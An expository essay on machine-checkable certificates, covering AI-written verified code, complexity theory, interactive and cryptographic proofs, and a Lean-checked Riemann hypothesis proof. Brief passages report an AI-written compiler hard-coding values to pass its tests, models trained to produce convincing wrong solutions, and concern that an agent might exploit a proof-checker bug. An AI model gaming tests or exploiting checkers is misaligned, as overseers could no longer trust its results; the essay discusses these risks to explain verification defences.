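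A script puts the model's text into the task file and rejects known ways of cheating, such as leaving a `sorry` or changing the goal to something trivially true. The proof checker then runs. If there are errors, the model receives them and tries again, up to five times for most tasks. The model can change the program as well as the proof, so it can choose a program that is easier to prove correct.

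### Success rates

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny, programmers write conditions next to their code and an SMT solver tries to prove them. Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean the model has to supply the proof itself, with help from tactics. Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models without any special training:

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
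|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The percentages leave out specifications that failed quality checks and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models solved 42%. The models could usually write the program but had more trouble with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did badly in Lean because they had learned it mainly from mathematics, and because they saw the state of the proof only a few times, while a human user sees it constantly. A Dafny success is easier to get, but the user has to trust the verifier and its solver, which is more software than the small kernel that checks every Lean proof.

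Some solutions met specifications that did not capture the intended task. In a sample of successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language.

These rates are for 2025 models and are probably well below what current models can do. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where models receive the program and must add only the missing proof hints, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test and adds tasks in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

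### Larger programs in 2026

Most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code. In 2026 programmers began reporting results on real software. ImperialViolet describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, written in Lean. The decompressor builds a table of states from the frequencies of the symbols in a file. Each state stands for a symbol and leads to a range of possible next states. The format's documentation gives three sample tables, which the programmer used as tests. Several language models could also prove, in about 20 minutes, that every table the program builds has these properties:

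- it has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states;
- each state leads only to states that exist;
- for each symbol that occurs and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The models had to rewrite some of the program to make it easier to reason about, and the decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. The theorem also allows more than one table. A program that gave each symbol the right number of states but in the wrong positions could satisfy all four conditions and still decode ordinary files incorrectly, so the three sample tables remain useful.

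Other projects were larger. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated workflow proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. De Moura describes how Ilya Sergey proved in Lean that the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, is sound. The borrow checker controls how programs share access to data. With Claude's help, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to work out the new proof strategies himself.

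Invariants, which Necula and Lee had to write by hand, have also become easier to find. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude Code can infer within minutes most of the invariants that Veil needs for simpler network protocols.

### The Lean port of zlib

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed the original library's tests, and then proved theorems about it. Work then began on a faster version with a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one, which serves as its specification.

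The main theorem about the result, called lean-zip, is that

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

for every compression level ℓ and any data d smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes). In other words, compressing the data and then decompressing the result always succeeds and returns the original. The limit is there because Claude's proof relied on "fuel", a fixed allowance of steps that shows a function always halts. De Moura expected a human engineer to remove it. Lean (2026), a set of slides from June, gives a newer version in which the caller chooses the maximum output size.

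*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a slide deck from March, sums up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This is stronger than the theorem, which has a size limit and covers decompression only of files that lean-zip has compressed itself, not of damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it can't by itself show that lean-zip uses the zlib format. Evidence for that has to come from the tests and from other theorems.

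Even so, a proof has an advantage over tests when an AI system writes the code. De Moura mentions a C compiler, written by AI agents, that hard-coded values to pass its test suite. A program can't satisfy a theorem about all inputs by hard-coding values for the tests.

### Two faults outside the proof

A kirancodes.me post describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and looks for crashes. The theorems and documentation were removed so that the AI agent running the test, also Claude, wouldn't know that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two faults.

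The first fault is in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the recorded size first. Nobody had written a specification for this part of lean-zip, so the fault did not contradict any theorem.

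The second fault is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this too. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

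Both faults start with the same unchecked number from the ZIP file. Requiring this number to be no larger than the file, and proving that lean-zip enforces this, would have protected lean-zip from both, but the runtime would still have been dangerous for other Lean programs.

Anyone who relies on the compiled program must assume that Lean's runtime is correct. The post suggests that every Lean proof also depends on this assumption, but a sceptic can check the round-trip theorem with a kernel such as nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime. The theorem is still true, because it describes lean-zip's functions as mathematical objects, for which 2⁶⁴ − 1 is an ordinary number and memory never runs out.

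The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is good evidence of Lean's value, but weaker evidence of the theorems' value. Lean's ordinary safeguards prevent most such errors even in programs that nobody has proved theorems about. The fuzzing also mainly tested for crashes and memory faults, not for files that decompressed to the wrong data.

Necula and Lee's scheme would have exposed the runtime fault, because their proofs are about machine code and their rules define addition with wrap-around. To certify the runtime's allocation code, a producer would have had to prove that 24 + n never wraps, and would have failed. But their proofs covered only memory safety in routines of a few dozen instructions, while the zlib theorem covers what a whole library computes.

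Developers have several ways to narrow the gap between a proved model and the program that runs. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, prove theorems about a Lean model and compare it with the Rust version that customers use, on about 100 million random tests a night. For Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, a tool translates the production Rust code into Lean, so the proofs concern that code. The most direct way is to prove that the machine code matches the Lean function, but this is still difficult. The ImperialViolet post describes an attempt using several language models and Amazon's Lean model of a processor. It worked for tiny functions, but one of the project's own small examples needed more memory than the computer had.

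## Which claims have short certificates: complexity, interaction and cryptographic proofs

The certificates described so far range in size from a pair of small numbers to more than two petabytes. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory solving problems takes, explains much of this range.

A type of claim belongs to the class NP if every true claim of that type has a short certificate that a fast checker accepts, and no false claim has one. "Short" and "fast" mean that the certificate's length and the checker's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. In symbols, there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time checker C such that, for every claim x,

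*x is true exactly when C accepts (x, w) for some w of length at most p(|x|).*

The definition combines soundness and completeness with a limit on the certificate's size. The claim x now includes the answer, as in "these cities have a round trip of at most 855,597 units". According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003 a trip of exactly that length through 24,978 places in Sweden. The trip is the certificate, and anyone with the distances can add up its length.

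The definition does not limit the time it takes to find w. P is the class of claims that a program can decide in polynomial time without a certificate, and nobody knows whether P equals NP. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a program can quickly translate any claim in NP into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true. A fast algorithm for SAT could therefore be used to decide every claim in NP quickly.

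### "No solution exists" and "this is the best"

The claim that a formula is unsatisfiable belongs to coNP, the class in which false claims have short certificates. Here the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which shows that the claim is false. Any claim in coNP can be efficiently translated into a claim that some formula is unsatisfiable. If all unsatisfiable formulas had short certificates in any format, every true claim in coNP would therefore have one too, and NP and coNP would be equal. Most researchers believe they aren't, but nobody has proved it, and even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't settle the question.

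Some claims that no better solution exists have short certificates. An odd-set cover can certify that a matching is the largest possible, and multipliers can certify that a solution to a linear program is optimal. No equivalent is known for travelling-salesman tours. Proving that Helsgaun's tour is the shortest requires showing that a tour of 855,597 units exists and that no shorter one does. The tour certifies only the first. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 69 units of the best possible, less than a hundredth of one percent. Closing that gap took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

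The size of a certificate also depends on its format. The pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, is obviously unsatisfiable. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its shortest refutations grow exponentially in resolution, where each step combines two clauses into a new one that follows from them. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that refutations of polynomial size exist if a proof may introduce new variables, as DRAT proofs may. Nobody has found formulas that provably need very long DRAT proofs.

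Claims about games are even harder to certify. Theorists study chess on n × n boards because the ordinary game has only finitely many positions. One line of play doesn't prove that White can force a win, because Black could have moved differently. A certificate has to cover every Black reply, then every reply to White's next move, and so on. With 30 possible replies each time, ten Black moves give 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. A table with one move for each position would avoid some repetition, but the number of positions also grows exponentially with the size of the board.

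Generalised chess is among the hardest problems in PSPACE if the rules end the game after a polynomial number of moves. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that without such a limit on moves, generalised chess is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Short certificates could still exist, but only if every problem solvable in exponential time has them, which hardly anyone expects.

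### The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a more precise guess about the difficulty of SAT. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three literals. Under ETH, there is some c > 0 such that every 3-SAT algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Trying every assignment takes time of about 2^n.

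On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted ETH. Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually falls below any fixed c, which is why the bound contradicts the hypothesis. It falls very slowly, though. Leaving out the hidden constant, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰.

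OpenAI had its model's proof checked in Lean, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three asked people not to treat their participation as certification. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume ETH was false. By then two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. A fatal error seems unlikely, given two algorithms from different companies, a Lean proof and these shorter versions.

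If the result stands, it shortens the longest certificates in theory. McConnell and colleagues' general construction builds a certificate from a program's correctness proof and the record of its run. Applied to the new algorithm, it would certify in 2^(o(n)) steps that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. That is fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any c > 0 once n is large, but still far from polynomial, so whether NP equals coNP would remain open.

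The result does not change the known lower bounds for resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988, without assuming ETH, that random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses almost always need resolution refutations of length 2^(cn) for some c > 0. A solver that only learns clauses produces a resolution refutation, so it still needs exponential time on these formulas. The new algorithms must therefore reason in some other way. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes the new refutations as a reminder of how valuable such unconditional results are.

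Nobody will run the new algorithms on real formulas. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Majdoddin estimates the formula size at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best existing ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowers it from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

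Some other problems would gain subexponential algorithms, such as finding a graph's largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Fortnow notes that the travelling-salesman problem would not, because translating it into 3-SAT needs too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. The natural translation uses about n · log n variables for n vertices, so the new bound gives an exponent of roughly n · √log n · log log n, which is larger than n.

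*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the saving to every problem whose certificates a Turing machine can guess and check in t steps. Trying all the guesses takes time 2^(O(t)). The paper's method replaces the t in the exponent with t · log log t / √log t. This is faster than exhaustive search for every problem in NP, but algorithms designed for a particular problem can save more.

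Hundreds of papers used ETH to show that other problems are hard. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these results survive with slightly smaller exponents. They prove that a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, which the new algorithms don't contradict. For example, translating 3-SAT into the problem of finding a round trip that visits every vertex of a planar graph once squares the problem's size. ETH ruled out algorithms faster than about 2^(√n) for this problem, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

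The beliefs that P ≠ NP and that NP ≠ coNP have a kind of support that ETH lacked. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed such conjectures. He gave two reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, and one such algorithm would solve every problem in NP. He found the second more convincing, and regretted that ETH and two other conjectures he believed had no comparable support. Algorithms found by AI now appear to have refuted all three. The belief that NP ≠ coNP does have comparable support, because short certificates for unsatisfiability would have equally sweeping consequences. Aaronson (2026) observed that a proof of P ≠ NP was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October, "surely not for lack of trying".

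### Freivalds' test

The checkers so far have had no chance of error. Allowing a tiny chance of error can sometimes let a checker do far less work, and may remove the need for a certificate.

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. The correct product is [[4, 4], [10, 8]], but the program returns C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here are all four possible vectors:

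| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | yes |

Two of the four vectors expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the 0/1 vectors r expose a wrong C. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of (AB − C)r by d, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. At least one vector in each such pair therefore exposes the error.

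Twenty rounds of the check, each with an independent random vector, all miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² multiplications, while twenty rounds need at most 6 billion. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI claimed in November that the best possible method needs about n^2.25 operations for n rows and columns. If so, even that method would be slower than the check for large enough n, since the check takes about n² operations.

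The program must not have access to r when it computes C. If the checker always used (1, 0), a dishonest program could put anything in the second column. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong product will pass. If a program submits a million wrong products and the checker tests each with twenty fresh rounds, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as about 60%. Twenty more rounds per product reduce that chance to less than one in a million.

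### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time but access to random numbers questions a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability, which repetition makes smaller. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

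Two graphs with different labels may have the same structure. A relabelling that turns one into the other certifies that they are the same, but nobody knows a short certificate that two graphs are different. There is, however, a simple interactive proof. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the prover, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will answer twenty questions correctly about one time in a million.

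In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs, so the theorem gives such proofs for claims about unsatisfiable formulas and games of polynomial length. The main technique turns a formula into a polynomial, with multiplication for "and" and 1 − x for "not". Summing the polynomial over all assignments of 0 and 1 then counts the formula's solutions.

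Suppose a prover falsely claims that the formula x ∧ y has no solutions. The formula's polynomial is xy, and its sum over the four assignments is 1, not the 0 that the claim implies. All arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime larger than the number of assignments.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The honest reply is x·0 + x·1 = x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the claim, so the prover sends the polynomial 0 instead.
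2. The verifier checks that 0 + 0 = 0, picks a random number, say x = 37, and asks for the polynomial in y that remains. The honest reply is 37y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, not the 0 that the first reply implied. The prover sends 0 again.
3. The verifier picks y = 52 and evaluates xy itself: 37 · 52 = 1,924, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 101. The prover's polynomial gives 0, so the verifier rejects.

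The lie would have survived only if the verifier had happened to pick a number where the false polynomial agreed with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round. Real protocols use much larger primes, which makes the chance much smaller. A 3-SAT formula with n variables needs only n rounds, even though the sum covers 2^n assignments.

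A record of the conversation isn't a certificate, because a prover who knew the questions in advance could have faked it. The verifier does little work, but the prover's work can still be exponential. IP = PSPACE guarantees that a convincing prover exists, but we may have no program that can do the prover's work. Czerner and colleagues' interactive proof system for unsatisfiability, discussed in the section on SAT solvers, aims to keep the prover's work close to the solver's. Their protocol covers the Davis–Putnam procedure, an early resolution method, but not the clause learning that modern solvers use.

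Interactive proofs also assume that each claim is true or false under a definition the verifier can use. In the example, the verifier ended by evaluating xy itself. For a claim like "this is good career advice", there is no polynomial to evaluate and no set of correct answers. The guarantee that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim is then meaningless, because nothing defines which claims are false. The verifier can still question the prover, but it may accept an answer only because the answer is persuasive.

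### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptography can turn many interactive proofs into ordinary certificates. The prover computes each of the verifier's "random" questions itself by applying a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, to everything sent so far. The prover can therefore work alone, and anyone can check the certificate later. Soundness is weaker, because certificates for false claims may exist, but finding one should take more computing power than any attacker has. Cryptographers call such a certificate a succinct argument if it is much shorter than the computation it covers.

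A company that sells access to a neural network could publish a commitment to the network's weights, which is a short fingerprint that ties the company to those weights without revealing them. It would send each output with a proof that the committed weights give that output for the user's input, and the user would check the proof against the fingerprint. Most of the work in a large network is matrix multiplication, for which protocols like the one above are efficient. Other operations need lookup tables, and the weights usually have to be rounded to whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different network from the original.

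These proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. The pass itself takes a graphics processor around a second. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported about 150 seconds for each token, or word fragment, from a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer one token at a time would take nearly 42 hours. Newer systems may well be faster, but proving times would have to fall a long way before a company could attach a proof to every reply.

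Checking takes less computation for someone who holds the weights. In *Slalom* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh let an untrusted graphics processor do a network's matrix multiplications and used Freivalds' test to check them inside a small protected part of the computer.

A proof of inference stops a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model or editing the output, but it does not show that the output is right. If the committed model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 7, when it is 21, the company can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer. The specification is only that this model produced this output, so for most users the proof is a partial certificate.

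### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to convince a verifier that their answers are correct. A self-proving model gives an answer, followed by either a proof or replies to the verifier's questions. Because the verifier is fixed and sound, training affects only how often the model succeeds.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, with the two multipliers from the first section as the certificate. An ordinary small language model gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but no proof, so a user couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They trained another model on examples of accepted proofs, and it produced a valid proof for about 60% of inputs. Reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that the verifier accepted, raised this to about 78%. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's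 algorithm to the training examples, without reinforcement learning, gave 96%.

Reinforcement learning against a proof checker applies the same principle to formal mathematics and verified software, with a kernel or SMT-based verifier in place of the short divisor test. Other researchers have replaced the fixed verifier with a trained one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and a larger model to write solutions that the small one would accept. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small one would learn to catch them. People working under a time limit then found the honest solutions easier to check.

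*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies several such arrangements, including some with more than one prover. Trained verifiers can handle tasks for which nobody has written a checker, but their soundness has been shown only experimentally, against the provers used in training and testing, and a stronger prover may find an argument that fools them.

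## Checking an AI proof no one can read: the Riemann hypothesis

A proof kernel applies fixed rules, so its soundness, unlike a trained verifier's, doesn't depend on the prover's capability. In November 2026 mathematicians relied on this property to decide whether to believe a proof nobody had read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a full written version would be unreadable, since a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

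The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 he conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a known estimate.

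The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after Alpöge released it. Nine days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
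4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard thought the questions mattered most for code written by AI systems. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities' checks correspond to these questions.

### Does the statement match?

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

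Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only zeros with real part greater than 1 would be true because no such zeros exist, and a kernel would accept a short proof of it.

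Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition leaves out 1 because the sum is infinite there. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives the function an artificial value at 1.

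A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes Mathlib's theory of the function, including the formal statement of the hypothesis, and appeared more than a year before Alpöge released his proof. A reader can trust the result without following the technical construction, because Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties.

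Other theorems are much harder to state. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard reports that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter for the statement. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

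### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running the elaborator on every file and passing the resulting proofs to the kernel, which can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could delete his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

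Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon followed, and dozens of others did the same. Sutherland published a log of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them again in a separate replay. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that people who compiled the code got the same file, and that an isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. These matches show that everyone checked the same proof and that no single computer had corrupted it, but a flaw in Lean itself would have appeared in every copy.

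The code directly depends only on Mathlib, so nobody had to examine a private library as well.

### Does it prove exactly that statement?

A project can compile and still not prove the advertised theorem. It might prove a weaker result, add an axiom, or replace the definition of `riemannZeta` with a function that has no unwanted zeros. Searching 17 million lines for such tricks by eye is impractical, so the communities used comparator, the tool described in the section on proof kernels.

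The user gives comparator a challenge file, which contains the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should be. For the Riemann hypothesis this can be very short. A Lean file of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states it in one line:

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`

If comparator accepts the submitted project, the project proves the same statement as the challenge file and relies only on axioms the user has allowed. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user has to trust the sandbox and the kernel, and must not run the tool from an account with special privileges. She must also not have compiled the submitted files beforehand, because hostile code in them could have altered the challenge file, and comparator would then check the proof against the wrong statement.

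Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that the project's five main theorems match their intended statements. The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the argument contains no `sorry`.

The five theorems also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function's, but with coefficients that repeat in a regular pattern, such as

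1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

This function helps describe how primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect a similar result. Alpöge wrote that he expected the method to extend to the Extended Riemann Hypothesis with more time.

### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

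Agreement between two kernels doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. That disproof was suspicious from the start because people expected the conjecture to be true. Most mathematicians also believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the conclusion of a proof that exploited a bug would not have raised the same suspicion.

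The communities therefore ran several checkers on an export of the proof, a data file that contains no code to run and so can't attack the computer that reads it:

| Checker | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The version supplied with Lean | Accepted |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Based on the official kernel, written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files |
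| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted |

Some checks continued after the communities had certified the proof. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log still listed two unfinished checks on 22 November: a recheck of the complete export with the official kernel and an end-to-end test.

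The nanoda run used at most 37 thread-hours. Checking the inequalities in the Kepler proof, which was mostly arithmetic, took about 5,000 processor-hours. Finding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Joachim Breitner had only just finished con-leche when the proof appeared. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he explains that two developments in 2026 made him want a checker that was proven sound. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. People also began to worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof it was asked for. Breitner says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

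His first attempt was a checker that justified each step as it went. It interpreted every Lean expression as a set and used a small built-in proof system for set theory, designed like the LCF kernels. Whenever it simplified an expression, it also had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. For example, before replacing "the function that adds 1, applied to 2" with "2 + 1", it had to prove that the first part was a function and that 2 was a legal input. Breitner and Claude worked on this for several weeks, and by the end it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. But the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

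Compiler developers face the same choice. A checker that justifies every step certifies each run separately, as translation validation does, while con-leche has a single proof that covers all its runs, as CompCert does. The first approach would have needed less theory, but the second is much faster for checking 17 million lines.

A soundness proof still relies on the kernel that accepted it and on having the right definition of a correct Lean proof. Con-leche was also only a few months old at most, so few people can have studied it closely. But its likely weaknesses differ from those of nanoda, which has been in use for much longer and has no soundness proof. An error in the Riemann proof would have to get past all these checkers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* makes much the same point. Sutherland put the chance that something was amiss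 at "approximately zero", which seems reasonable.

### Certified and understood

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The joint statement leaves explaining the new ideas to future work.

Mathematicians can use the result before anyone explains it, because they need only the statement. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller proved that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. That hypothesis now appears to be true, and Miller's argument does not depend on why.

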